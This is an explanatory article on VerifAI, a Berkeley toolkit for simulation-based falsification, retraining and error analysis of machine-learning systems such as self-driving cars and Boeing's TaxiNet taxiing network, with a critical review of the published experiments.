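# VerifAI, a toolkit for testing and improving systems that contain machine learning

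## Where VerifAI came from, 2016 to 2018

VerifAI is an open-source toolkit for testing and improving systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in 2019. The user supplies a simulator, a model of the system and a requirement that the system must meet. VerifAI runs the system through many simulated situations, searches for those where it breaks the requirement, and gives the user material for explaining the failures and retraining the component that caused them. VerifAI belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science in which engineers state mathematically what a system must do and then check whether it does.

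The Berkeley group developed most of VerifAI's techniques before the toolkit itself, partly under a project called VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems). The US National Science Foundation gave VeHICaL a "Frontier" award of $4.6 million over five years (TerraSwarm Research Center, *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award*, 2016). According to *VeHICaL*, by the project's leader, Seshia (2018), it mainly aimed to design controls and human interfaces together for machines whose operators share control with automation, chiefly semi-autonomous cars and drones. *VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the toolkit, also acknowledges funding from three more National Science Foundation grants, two programmes of the US defence research agency DARPA, and two Berkeley research centres,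 iCyPhy and Berkeley Deep Drive.

### Specifying the whole system

A formal verification tool takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property the system should have. It checks whether the system has the property, sometimes producing a proof if it does and usually producing an example of the failure if it doesn't. Chip designers use such tools routinely. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), which first appeared in 2016, explained why machine learning complicates all three inputs.

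The property is the hardest to formalize, because nobody knows how to define mathematically what it means for an image to contain a pedestrian. With such a definition, engineers would hardly need a neural network to find one. The system is also hard to model, because a deep network has many parameters and its input has many dimensions. It may be impossible even to list the things in the environment that matter in rush-hour traffic, let alone everything they might do. Engineers traditionally handle an uncertain environment with a loose model that allows more than can really happen, but in traffic such a model would produce too many false alarms to be useful. Seshia and colleagues listed two further challenges, concerning the computing machinery for verification and the design of systems that are correct from the outset.

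They got around the first difficulty by specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, "the car always keeps a minimum distance from other objects" is easy to state precisely and does not mention neural networks. If the network misses a pedestrian but the car stops anyway, the requirement is still met.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia turned this idea into a working method in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017). A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and controls physical machinery. Falsification is a search for conditions under which the system violates its specification, and a test that produces a violation is called a counterexample. One counterexample proves that the system has a fault, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system has none, though a thorough search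 may add some confidence.

### Turning a requirement into a number

The search can be automated only if a program can check the requirement. VerifAI's standard language for requirements is Metric Temporal Logic (MTL), a formal language for stating what must hold over time. Its formulas combine simple conditions, such as "the distance exceeds 5 metres", using "and", "or" and "not", and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which can have time limits. For example, "the car reaches its goal within 100 seconds" uses "eventually" with a 100-second limit. The 2017 work used Signal Temporal Logic, a closely related language for real-valued signals.

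A formula of this kind can yield a robustness value as well as true or false. The value is positive if a simulated run satisfies the specification and negative if the run violates it, and its size measures by how much. For example, a specification might require a car always to stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle. Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, translates this into a number by subtracting the required distance from the actual one at each moment, then taking the smallest result over the whole run. If the simulator records distances of 8, 6 and 3 metres, the differences are 3, 1 and −2, so the robustness value is −2. A run with distances of 8, 7 and 5.5 metres passes narrowly, with a value of 0.5. In other formulas, "not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "eventually" takes the largest value over time.

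With this number, falsification becomes minimization, since the search can move from a run that scores 20 to one that scores 0.5 and then towards one below zero. But Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the number can change abruptly and that quantities with large magnitudes can dominate it. For example, a specification that combines metres of distance with radians of steering angle may need rescaling so that both affect the search.

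### Searching over meaningful features

In 2017, Dreossi and colleagues used an automatic emergency braking system as their example. An image classifier checks camera pictures for obstacles ahead, and a controller brakes if necessary. There are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and almost all of them are noise that no camera would record. So the researchers described each picture by three numbers between 0 and 1: the sideways position of a car on the road, its distance and the brightness of the scene. An image generator turned any three such numbers into a picture. A set of meaningful settings like this is called an abstract feature space, and it later became the basis of all VerifAI's functions.

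The method is "compositional" because it examines the driving and the vision separately before combining them. It first simulates the brake with an imaginary perfect classifier and records which combinations of speed and distance are safe. It then does the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong. Combinations that are safe in the first case but unsafe in the second form a "region of uncertainty", the only region where the classifier's answer decides the outcome. The method then generates pictures that match this region and checks which ones the real classifier gets wrong. Finally, a falsifier runs the complete system on the misclassified cases.

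One of the classifiers, a well-known image network called AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. With an initial speed of 25 mph, a distance of 40 metres and a dim picture of a car in that position, the robustness value was −24.60. The specification required only that the distance stay above zero, so the simulated car evidently ran well past the obstacle. At 27 mph and 45 metres, the value was −23.86, but it rose to 9.09 when the researchers moved the car in the picture to one side, where AlexNet could recognize it. This is good evidence that the vision error caused the crash. Other errors were harmless. Inception-v3, a second network, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but at that range the brake uses radar instead of the classifier.

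The group also built a version in a driving simulator from the education company Udacity, with a cow as the obstacle. The network reached 95% accuracy on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images the analysis found still led to a collision. Both studies are demonstrations on small models. In the first study, the researchers had to set by hand how distance in the image corresponded to distance in the simulation.

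### How the samplers choose the next test

Even an abstract feature space has too many points to test them all, so VerifAI offers several samplers, which are algorithms that pick the next test. Some samplers are active, meaning they use the results of earlier tests, and the rest are passive.

The simplest method is uniform random sampling, which is passive and gives every point an equal chance of being chosen. If one situation in 10,000 leads to a failure, a random search needs 10,000 tests on average to find one. A single simulation can take a minute or more (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*). At a minute each, 10,000 tests would take about a week.

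Random points also leave gaps and clusters. A Halton sequence, the other main passive choice, uses a fixed rule to spread its points more evenly. The rule produces the *i*-th value by writing *i* in a prime base, reversing the digits and putting them after the point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are written 1, 10, 11 and 100, so the first four values are 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each new value falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. A second feature uses base 3, which gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9, and every further feature gets its own prime. Mathematicians measure evenness by discrepancy, the largest difference between the share of points in any box and the share of the space the box occupies. In an example by Dang (2018), 100 Halton points have a discrepancy of 0.05, compared with 0.1 for 100 points from an ordinary random-number generator.

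The cross-entropy method is active. de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, describe it as a loop:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the possible tests, for instance a uniform one.
2. Draw a batch of tests from it, run them and score them.
3. Keep the best-scoring few, typically between 1% and 10%.
4. Change the distribution so that it resembles the ones kept, and go back to step 2.

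Their toy problem is to guess a hidden string of ten zeros and ones when the only feedback is the number of correct digits. The method makes 50 guesses a round, uses only the best tenth, and settles on the right string after three rounds.

VerifAI's version divides the range of each feature into equal buckets and gives every bucket a probability. It treats low robustness values as good scores, so probability shifts towards the buckets that produce failures. In the source code of Scenic, the companion language in which users describe scenes, positive feedback does not change the distribution by default. The sampler therefore learns nothing from near misses, and until it finds its first violation it does no better than its starting distribution. After that it can find failures quickly, but they tend to be similar. Viswanadha and colleagues found that it produced many counterexamples, but with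 less variety than those from other samplers.

Bayesian optimization, also active, suits simulations that are slow or need a lot of computing power. It uses the tests so far to build a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested point and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks a point where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is large, runs that test and updates the model. The score can be the robustness value or another objective that the user provides. VerifAI also has a simulated annealing sampler, a random walk that is more likely to step towards lower scores. Dreossi and colleagues called it passive in 2019, but *Search Techniques*, in VerifAI's documentation, lists it as active. "Active" fits better because the standard form of the algorithm compares scores at every step.

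### Retraining on failures

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tried to correct a model's errors by adding them to its training set. Data augmentation means adding examples to a training set to improve the model. Engineers usually crop, flip or blur the pictures they already have, without regard to what the model has learned. The Berkeley group added only new pictures that the model got wrong.

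The model was squeezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in road scenes. An image generator made all the pictures by pasting up to three cars onto a road background. It had 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, and its 14 settings controlled which background and cars appeared, where the cars went, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Because the generator placed the cars, it could label every picture automatically. The researchers trained squeezeDet on 1,500 random pictures and tested it on 750 others. Precision (the share of predicted boxes that match a car) and recall (the share of cars that the network finds) were both 0.98.

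On a set of counterexamples from random sampling, precision fell to about 0.62 and recall to 0.74. A low average was certain because the researchers counted a picture as a counterexample only if precision or recall on it was below 0.75. They also found 103 errors in 10,000 random pictures, or about 1%, which is a better indication of how often the network failed.

The researchers then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each sampler, added half to the training set and kept the other half for testing. They compared the retrained networks with one trained with standard data augmentation. The table gives the average gain over five sets of counterexamples, in percentage points.

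| Method of augmentation | Gain in precision | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (crop, flip, blur) | 4.91 | 4.46 |
| Random counterexamples | 14.43 | 14.56 |
| Halton counterexamples | 16.05 | 13.32 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 16.11 | 6.18 |
| Random counterexamples, kept a minimum distance apart | 14.95 | 14.26 |

The recall figure for Halton sampling is the average of the detailed results, but Dreossi and colleagues state it as 14.57 and conclude that Halton sampling tends to do best on both measures taken together. With the corrected figure, it is ahead of plain random sampling on precision but behind on recall, and the two differ little overall. The lack of variety in the cross-entropy counterexamples limited the improvement. Recall rose by 21 points on the counterexamples that cross-entropy sampling had produced, but by less than 4 points on each of the other four sets.

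All the counterexample methods beat standard augmentation by a wide margin. The experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from selecting for errors, because standard augmentation altered old pictures, while the other methods added 750 new scenes. A fair control would have added 750 new scenes without selecting for errors, but the researchers did not run one.

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the cycle of searching and retraining, using random sampling. The first search for counterexamples took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50. Meanwhile, precision on the ordinary test set stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. They treat the growing effort as an informal measure of assurance in the model. It does provide some assurance, but it only measures how hard it was for one sampler to find errors among the pictures that one generator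 could make. The networks of the third round also still made some of the old errors, reaching a precision of only 0.71 to 0.84 on the counterexamples from the first round.

The group deliberately used only synthetic pictures to keep the training and test data comparable, so none of these gains is evidence of improvement on photographs of real roads. The group left tests on real photographs to future work, and a later trial on an aircraft-taxiing network from Boeing also found its failures in simulation.

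### What an error table can explain

The 2018 work also introduced the error table, which VerifAI inherited. The table has one row for each counterexample and one column for each feature of the test, such as car model, background or brightness. Its creators hoped that patterns in the table would explain the failures in terms an engineer could use.

For features without a natural order, the analysis counts which combinations occur most often. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 (2.6%) showed a forest road with one white car driving away from the camera and the other cars facing it. The researchers took this to mean that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But the analysis covered only failures, with no successes for comparison. If that combination also made up 2.6% of all the pictures generated, the network failed on it no more often than on other pictures.

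For ordered features such as brightness, the method uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads the most and gives each feature a weight in that direction. Dreossi and colleagues contradict themselves about what these weights mean. Their rule is that the model is sensitive to features with small weights, while the values of features with large weights hardly matter. But in their first example, they find large weights for the first car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44), and conclude that the model is sensitive to these three features. Later, they find weights of 0.77 for position and 0.28 to 0.44 for sharpness, contrast and brightness, and conclude that the model is more sensitive to changes in the image than to the placing of the cars, which follows the original rule.

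The original rule is somewhat reasonable, because a feature's value may not matter much if failures occur across its whole range. But the spread of the failures also depends on how widely the sampler varied the feature, so neither interpretation is reliable without comparing the failures with the successful tests.

The table was more useful as a guide for further searching. When the researchers restricted the sampler to the regions the analysis had picked out, 10,000 tests produced 329 errors, compared with 103 for random sampling over the whole space. This comparison takes successes into account and shows that errors were about three times as common in the chosen regions, but it does not show which features made the difference. Halton sampling, with no guidance, found 287 errors. That number is puzzling, since an evenly spread sequence ought to find errors about as often as random draws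 do. It is also hard to reconcile with the group's report that finding a counterexample took 92 seconds on average with Halton sampling and 30 with random sampling. Halton sequences can cover a space of many dimensions rather unevenly at first, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

The one clear practical benefit of the guided search was that retraining needed fewer pictures. Retraining with 250 of its pictures brought the network to roughly the same accuracy as retraining with 750 from the other counterexample methods.

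## The 2019 release and how the toolkit works

Dreossi and colleagues presented VerifAI in 2019 at Computer Aided Verification, a leading conference on formal methods. The release combined the group's falsification, retraining and error tables in one Python toolkit and added ways to choose parameters. VerifAI has a 3-Clause BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code.

The user first sets up a simulator and then supplies the three usual inputs of formal verification:

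- a model of the system that the simulator can run, including the code of its controllers and perception software and a description of how the machine moves
- a probabilistic model of the environment, covering where other objects can be and how they behave
- a property that the system should have in that environment

The property can be an MTL formula, an objective function or Python code. One example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* is the formula `G(collisioncone0 & collisioncone1 & collisioncone2)`. `G` means "always", `&` means "and", and each name stands for a signal about one traffic cone. The formula evidently requires the car to avoid all three cones throughout the run.

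### One test through the loop

In the same example, every test consists of 13 values. They include the car's cruising speed, the driver's reaction time, small shifts in the cones' positions, and the colour and angle of a broken-down car behind the cones. A single test goes through these steps:

1. The sampler picks the 13 values.
2. VerifAI acts as a server and sends the values to the simulator over a socket, a channel through which two running programs exchange data.
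3. On the simulator's side, a function called `simulate` sets up the scene, runs it and returns a trace, which is a record of what happened over time, such as the path of each object.
4. The trace goes back over the socket to the monitor, the part of VerifAI that checks the property. The monitor turns the trace into a score.
5. If the score is below a threshold, VerifAI adds the test to the error table as a counterexample.
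6. If the sampler is active, the score also goes back to it.

The documentation's example settings use a threshold of 0.5, which suits a monitor that returns only true or false, counted as 1 and 0. For a monitor that returns a robustness value, the natural threshold is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a run that satisfied the specification by 0.3 metres would count as a failure.

The example settings also discard every test that the system passes. Users can keep those tests by changing one option, which is worth doing if they want to explain the failures, because they need successes to compare them with. The 2018 error tables lacked such successes.

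### The simulator as a black box

VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. This makes new simulators easy to connect. According to VerifAI's *Servers and Clients*, the user has to write only the `simulate` function. A company can therefore keep the simulator it already has. The controller and perception software can be any code that runs, with or without machine learning.

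The main drawback is that VerifAI gets information about the system only at the points it tests. It has no equations for calculating what happens between two tests, or which small change to a scene would make the outcome worse, so each piece of information requires a full simulation. According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, each run of the traffic-cone example covers about 16 seconds of simulated time and may take longer in real time because of the neural network and the graphics. At 16 seconds each, 1,000 tests take almost four and a half hours.

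With a black box, VerifAI also cannot distinguish a fault in the system from a fault in the simulator. If the simulated camera makes cones look unlike real ones, the simulation may produce failures that never happen on a road and miss others that do. In the 2019 paper, Dreossi and colleagues planned to add symbolic methods, which reason about many inputs at once instead of running them one by one.

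### Boxes or a Scenic program

The user can define the abstract feature space in two ways. The first is to build it from boxes, which are ranges of numbers in one or more dimensions, and finite sets of values, which suit features such as a car's model. The user combines these into structures with named parts and arrays that repeat a part. For example, a car could be a structure with a position and a heading, and traffic could be an array of four cars. A list can vary in length, say from one to ten cars. VerifAI can flatten the nested description into a single row of values, with placeholders for absent cars, so that every test has the same columns.

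Relationships between objects are hard to express with boxes alone. If the boxes for two cars' positions overlap, some tests will put both cars in the same place.

The other way is to write a program in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language from the same group. A Scenic program describes a distribution of scenes, and each run produces one. The program can place objects relative to each other and reject scenes that break a stated condition. Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, give the example `require distance to taxi <= 5`, which keeps only scenes with the taxi at most 5 metres away. Scenic can rule out some impossible positions before sampling, so it wastes fewer attempts. It samples at random by default, but a program can let VerifAI's other samplers set some of the values.

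The 2019 paper illustrated the language with a real accident. In March 2017, a self-driving Uber car was going straight through an intersection in Tempe, Arizona, when a human driver turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. Dreossi and colleagues printed part of a simplified program for the scene, which works as follows:

- `ego = Car on egoLane.median` places a car at a random point on the centre line of its lane, with every point equally likely. The name `ego` marks it as the car under test.
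- `Car on leftTurnLane.median` places the turning car in the same way in the left-turn lane.
- `spot = OrientedPoint on blockLane.median` picks a random point in a lane of stopped traffic. An oriented point has a direction as well as a position, so the following lines can place things beside it or behind it.
- `laneNoise = (-0.5, 0.5)` draws a number between −0.5 and 0.5, with all values equally likely.
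- `Car at spot offset by laneNoise @ 0` places the stopped car that blocks the view. The `@` sign joins two numbers into a vector, the first for the sideways shift and the second for the shift along the lane. This car is therefore up to half a metre to the left or right of the chosen point, and neither ahead of it nor behind it.
- The last line places one more stopped car, with `(-5, -8)` as the second number, which puts it 5 to 8 metres further back.

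Scenic draws `laneNoise` only once per scene, so both stopped cars have the same sideways shift. To vary them separately, a programmer would have to write the range twice. The syntax has changed a little since 2019, and in current versions of Scenic the word `new` goes before each object.

The program sets only the starting positions. In the 2019 release, controllers in the simulator moved the cars. Scenic gained support for moving agents later.

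### Six uses

Dreossi and colleagues listed six uses for the toolkit, all of which work on the same feature space.

| Use | What VerifAI returns |
|---|---|
| Falsification | Counterexamples, with traces of the runs that violate the property |
| Fuzz testing | Traces of random runs from the environment model |
| Data augmentation | New examples for training and testing a learned component |
| Error-table analysis | Features of the tests that are associated with failure |
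| Model-parameter synthesis | Values of a model's parameters for which the property holds |
| Hyperparameter synthesis | Training settings that produce a model with the property |

### Fuzz testing the Tempe crash

Fuzz testing means feeding a program many random inputs to see whether it breaks. VerifAI draws its random inputs from the environment model, so they are all variations of one scenario. If the model is realistic, the share of random runs that end in a crash estimates how likely a crash is. With an active sampler, that share is usually too high because the sampler keeps returning to the regions where it has found failures.

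For the Tempe scenario, the researchers ran simulations from random starting positions in Webots, a robotics simulator. The turning car tried to follow an ideal left-turn path computed from OpenStreetMap data. The other car either kept a constant speed or made an emergency stop when it received a warning from a "smart intersection", an imagined roadside system that detects the turning car. The user can choose when the warning goes out. A setting of zero sends it as the turning car enters the intersection, a positive value sends it while the car is still some distance away, and a negative value sends it after the car is some distance inside.

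Dreossi and colleagues write that this let them determine how much warning the car needs to avoid an accident reliably. They do not report that amount, the number of simulations they ran, or the number that ended in a crash, so the demonstration illustrates how someone could study the question but is not evidence about smart intersections. The version of the example in VerifAI's documentation would not count crashes, because it gives every run a score of infinity, which is never a violation. To find crashes, the user has to inspect the simulations or write a monitor.

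### An orange car behind the cones

The falsification example is more informative, because the researchers traced a crash to a particular error. A simulated car had to drive around traffic cones and a broken-down car that blocked its lane. It followed the lane using image processing without machine learning, while a version of squeezeDet estimated the distance to the cones. When the estimate fell below 15 metres, the car changed lanes. The specification required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot while changing lanes.

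In a scene from Scenic, the falsifier made small changes to the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. In one failure the broken-down car was orange, and the network detected it instead of the cones. The car began to change lanes too early, completed only part of the manoeuvre and crashed. In a preprint of the paper, Dreossi and colleagues had described the lane change as too late. Later figures from Seshia and colleagues support the published account, giving the true distance as 30 and the network's estimate as 14.5, just below the 15-metre trigger.

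An estimate of 15.5 would have been almost as wrong, but it would not have started the lane change. Seshia and colleagues suggest fixing this by either retraining the network on pictures from the counterexamples or redesigning the controller around different assumptions.

Dreossi and colleagues say that active samplers that used the robustness value found such scenes efficiently. But they do not report how many tests the search needed or how many failures it found, and they do not compare it with random sampling.

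In VerifAI's example settings, the three colour values of the broken-down car range from 0.5 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0 to 0.5. If these are the usual amounts of red, green and blue, the range is centred on a brownish orange and leaves out white, black, pure blue and pure green. If the researchers used the same range in the paper, the search was limited to colours fairly close to orange. Finding the orange car among cars of every colour would have been a stronger result.

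### Choosing pictures for retraining

For data augmentation and error-table analysis, the 2019 paper mostly relied on the group's 2018 experiments with squeezeDet and gave no new figures. The toolkit offers three ways to turn an error table into pictures for retraining. It can pick counterexamples at random, pick the *k* most similar to each other (the documentation's example uses *k* = 4), or generate new pictures from a principal component analysis of the table. Very similar pictures would help most for correcting one particular error, but like the cross-entropy counterexamples of 2018, they would probably improve the network less overall.

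VerifAI can also use the error table to direct a search that is still running.

### Tuning models and training

The last two demonstrations used OpenAI Gym, a collection of small environments for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

In the first, a neural network had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers trained it for 100,000 episodes and then used VerifAI to vary the cart's starting position and angle and the pole's mass and length. During training, the network lost reward if the cart moved more than 2.4 metres or the pole leaned more than 12 degrees. For the tests, they loosened these limits by 0.1 metres and 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 tests.

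It is unclear what this 3.8% measures. Dreossi and colleagues say in the text that the reward function guided the sampling, but in the results caption they call the tested values "randomly-sampled". If the values were random, 3.8% estimates how often the controller fails over the tested ranges, but if the sampling was steered toward failures, the true share is probably lower. The paper also does not state the ranges, and any controller would fail at some values in a wide enough range of masses and lengths.

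The cart-pole example is an odd illustration of parameter synthesis, since the researchers used it to find settings where a finished controller fails. The 962 successful tests do give the user masses and lengths that the controller can handle. But the researchers claimed to be the first to apply such methods to the parameters of machine-learning models, and they did not choose a neural network's parameters in any of the paper's demonstrations.

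The second Gym example came closer to synthesis. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up a steep hill, so it must learn to build up momentum. The features were the training algorithm, chosen from a fixed list, and the amount of training. Both are hyperparameters, settings that an engineer chooses before training begins. For each test, VerifAI's partner program trained a network with those settings and measured how close the car got to its goal.

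The researchers negated the objective, so that the falsifier counted a car that reached the top as a "violation". The table of counterexamples therefore became a list of settings that worked. The same trick works for any property with a score, so it is easy to add to a falsifier. But running it takes a lot of computation, because each test includes a full training process.

The paper does not report which algorithms or amounts of training succeeded, or how many settings the researchers tried. It does report that principal component analysis revealed which hyperparameters the training was most sensitive to. This is doubtful because there were only two hyperparameters, and one of them, the choice of algorithm, has no natural order, while VerifAI reserves this analysis for ordered features. Chance also affects reinforcement learning, so settings that worked once may not work again. Neither Gym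 example is easy to rerun today, because both need an old software package incompatible with the toolkit's other examples.

### What was new in 2019

Dreossi and colleagues claimed that VerifAI was the first tool to combine the six uses, with one feature space, one modelling language and one set of search algorithms. An earlier tool, S-TaLiRo, already performed falsification in 2011. It searched for violations of temporal-logic requirements in cyber-physical systems and, like VerifAI, used robustness values to guide the search.

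C2E2, another earlier tool the VerifAI paper cites, can prove that a model of a system is safe for a limited time, which VerifAI cannot do. It starts from a simulated run and calculates a region that contains every run from nearby starting points. The proof succeeds if such regions cover all the starting points and contain no unsafe state. But C2E2 needs a mathematical model of the system, and nobody has one for a large neural network processing camera images in traffic.

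In the published paper, Dreossi and colleagues also say that the Berkeley group was the first to extend falsification to systems with machine learning. In the preprint, they had credited "us and others", citing a 2018 paper by Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues on simulated tests for self-driving cars. Fainekos had also helped create S-TaLiRo. Both statements can be true, because the Berkeley group published its method in 2017, but by 2019 VerifAI was not the only option for this kind of search.

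The claim about integration is therefore the more important one, and it is plausible. When every function uses the same features, a user can find failures, look for a pattern, search around it and generate new training data without translating between tools. But the 2019 demonstrations showed these uses separately. For example, the researchers did not report retraining the network that mistook the orange car for cones, or testing whether the car using it then drove safely.

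Other researchers were trying to prove properties of neural networks in isolation. A typical property is that a network gives the same answer for every picture that differs only slightly from a given one. Such a proof covers infinitely many pictures, which sampling cannot do. But it does not establish that the answer is right or that a car using the network will stop in time, so Dreossi and colleagues reasonably describe this work as complementary to theirs. Proofs about whole systems with neural networks remained limited. In *Case Study*, a 2020 study of a small autonomous racing car, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues noted that researchers had evaluated the existing methods only on systems with few dimensions or in constrained environments.

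The word "formal" in VerifAI's description refers to the models and specifications. Scenic programs and MTL formulas have precise meanings, but the toolkit checks a formula only on the runs it simulates, so a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that other runs would satisfy it. Suppose the cart-pole controller's true failure rate in random tests were 3.8%. A user who ran only 20 tests, the default in the documentation's version of the example, would have a 46% chance of seeing no failure. A thousand random tests without a failure would be much better evidence, but the user could still say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.3%, and only for the chosen simulator and ranges.

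## Two industrial trials in 2020

In 2020 the Berkeley group published two trials of VerifAI with industrial partners. In the first, the researchers used the toolkit to find failures in aircraft software from Boeing, explain them, retrain the network and test it again. The 2019 demonstrations had shown these uses one at a time. In the second trial, a real car on a track repeated tests first run in simulation.

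### Boeing's taxiing network

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, studied TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for DARPA's Assured Autonomy project. A neural network uses each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the plane is to the left or right of the runway's centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer.

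Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which pictures it had used for training, so they could not focus their search on known gaps in the training data. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings and trained their own copy of TaxiNet. They then repeated all the experiments in case differences between the two teams' computers had affected the results. The conclusions held, and the published figures come from this second round.

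Boeing's main requirement was that the plane always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. In many tests the plane started up to 8 metres away, so the researchers used a weaker version, in which the plane had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. In MTL this is an "eventually" with a 10-second limit, followed by an "always".

The simulations ran in the X-Plane flight simulator. The researchers wrote a client that runs inside X-Plane and uses the X-Plane Connect plugin to read and set "datarefs", the named values that hold the simulator's state, such as the weather and aircraft positions. A Scenic program can put a distribution on any dataref. According to Scenic's *Supported Simulators*, this interface is part of VerifAI.

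The search covered six features:

- the plane's starting distance along the runway
- its starting distance from the centre line
- its starting angle
- the type of cloud, from six options
- the amount of rain
- the time of day

The Scenic program chose times between 6 am and 6 pm, positions along the first 2,000 metres of the runway, and angles up to 30 degrees from straight ahead. Rain fell in a third of the scenes, and only from clouds that could produce it. The researchers had also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but they dropped it because it had almost no effect.

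TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% the plane left the runway entirely. The planes often started far from the centre line and at an awkward angle, so these percentages don't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in ordinary taxiing. But the researchers chose the ranges of starting positions and angles so that the plane could always reach the line in time, which means the failures were real faults in the simulated system.

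### Dim mornings, an intersection and a shadow

This time the error table included successful runs as well as failures. The researchers plotted the robustness value against one feature at a time and looked for places where it dropped. They did not need principal component analysis because there were only six features.

TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where the plane veered off completely. The airport map showed that another runway crossed this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated pictures the crossing hid both the centre line and the edge markings.

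At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Too much light could not explain the 2 pm result, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers compared pictures from different times and noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

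To test this explanation, they fixed the plane's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran the tests with and without shadows in X-Plane. With shadows, performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon, and without them the fluctuations disappeared. This is much better evidence than a pattern in an error table, because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs. People came up with the explanation by looking at pictures, though they used VerifAI's results to guide their search.

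Fremont and colleagues say that failures like these could easily arise in the real world. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only shadows simulated in X-Plane. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test autonomous vehicles, reports that practitioners find lighting and shadows, among other things, costly or difficult to simulate faithfully.

To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, the researchers also repeated the failed tests with the controller using the plane's true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The plane then met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

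### Connecting Scenic to the samplers

A Scenic program originally described a fixed distribution, which an active sampler could not adjust. To let the two work together, the researchers added external parameters, which are values in a Scenic program that other software chooses.

The change to a program is small. In the documentation in Scenic's source code, `Range(5, 15)` draws a number between 5 and 15 in the ordinary random way, while `VerifaiRange(5, 15)` leaves the choice to VerifAI. The default is the Halton sampler, and the line `param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'` switches to cross-entropy. Scenic then produces each scene as follows:

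1. It passes the score of the previous test, if there is one, to the external sampler.
2. The sampler returns values for all the external parameters.
3. Scenic treats these as fixed and draws the remaining values at random.
4. If the scene breaks one of the program's conditions, Scenic rejects it and tries again.

One program can therefore, for example, draw the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution while Bayesian optimization chooses the distance between them. Rejected scenes aren't simulated, so they have no score. Scenic reports a positive number for them by default, so the cross-entropy sampler ignores them. Users of other active samplers have to choose a suitable value themselves.

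Users can also give cross-entropy sampling a starting distribution. An engineer who suspects that failures occur around 10 metres can start the search there instead of spreading it evenly.

### Retraining TaxiNet

The simplest remedy was to retrain TaxiNet from scratch on new pictures. The researchers generated scenes with the program they had used for testing and took one picture of each. They kept the training settings and the sizes of the training and validation sets unchanged. They trained one network on randomly chosen scenes and another on scenes chosen by the Halton sampler.

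Both networks performed consistently throughout the day, but neither handled the intersection well. For a third network, the researchers changed the program to produce more pictures of the difficult places. They raised the share of scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50% and the share in the first 400 metres, another weak spot, from 20% to 35%.

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
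|---|---|---|
| Original TaxiNet | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with emphasis on difficult places | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the first step, which used no counterexamples. The new training pictures came from the same distribution as the tests, which Boeing's original pictures probably matched less well. Writing a Scenic program that covered a wide range of conditions therefore helped more than knowing where TaxiNet failed.

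The difference between 82% and 83% could easily be due to chance, even with 4,000 runs for each network. The drop in runs that left the runway, from 3.9% to 0.6%, is too large to be due to chance. But the researchers report only one network for each method, and training the same network twice can give different results.

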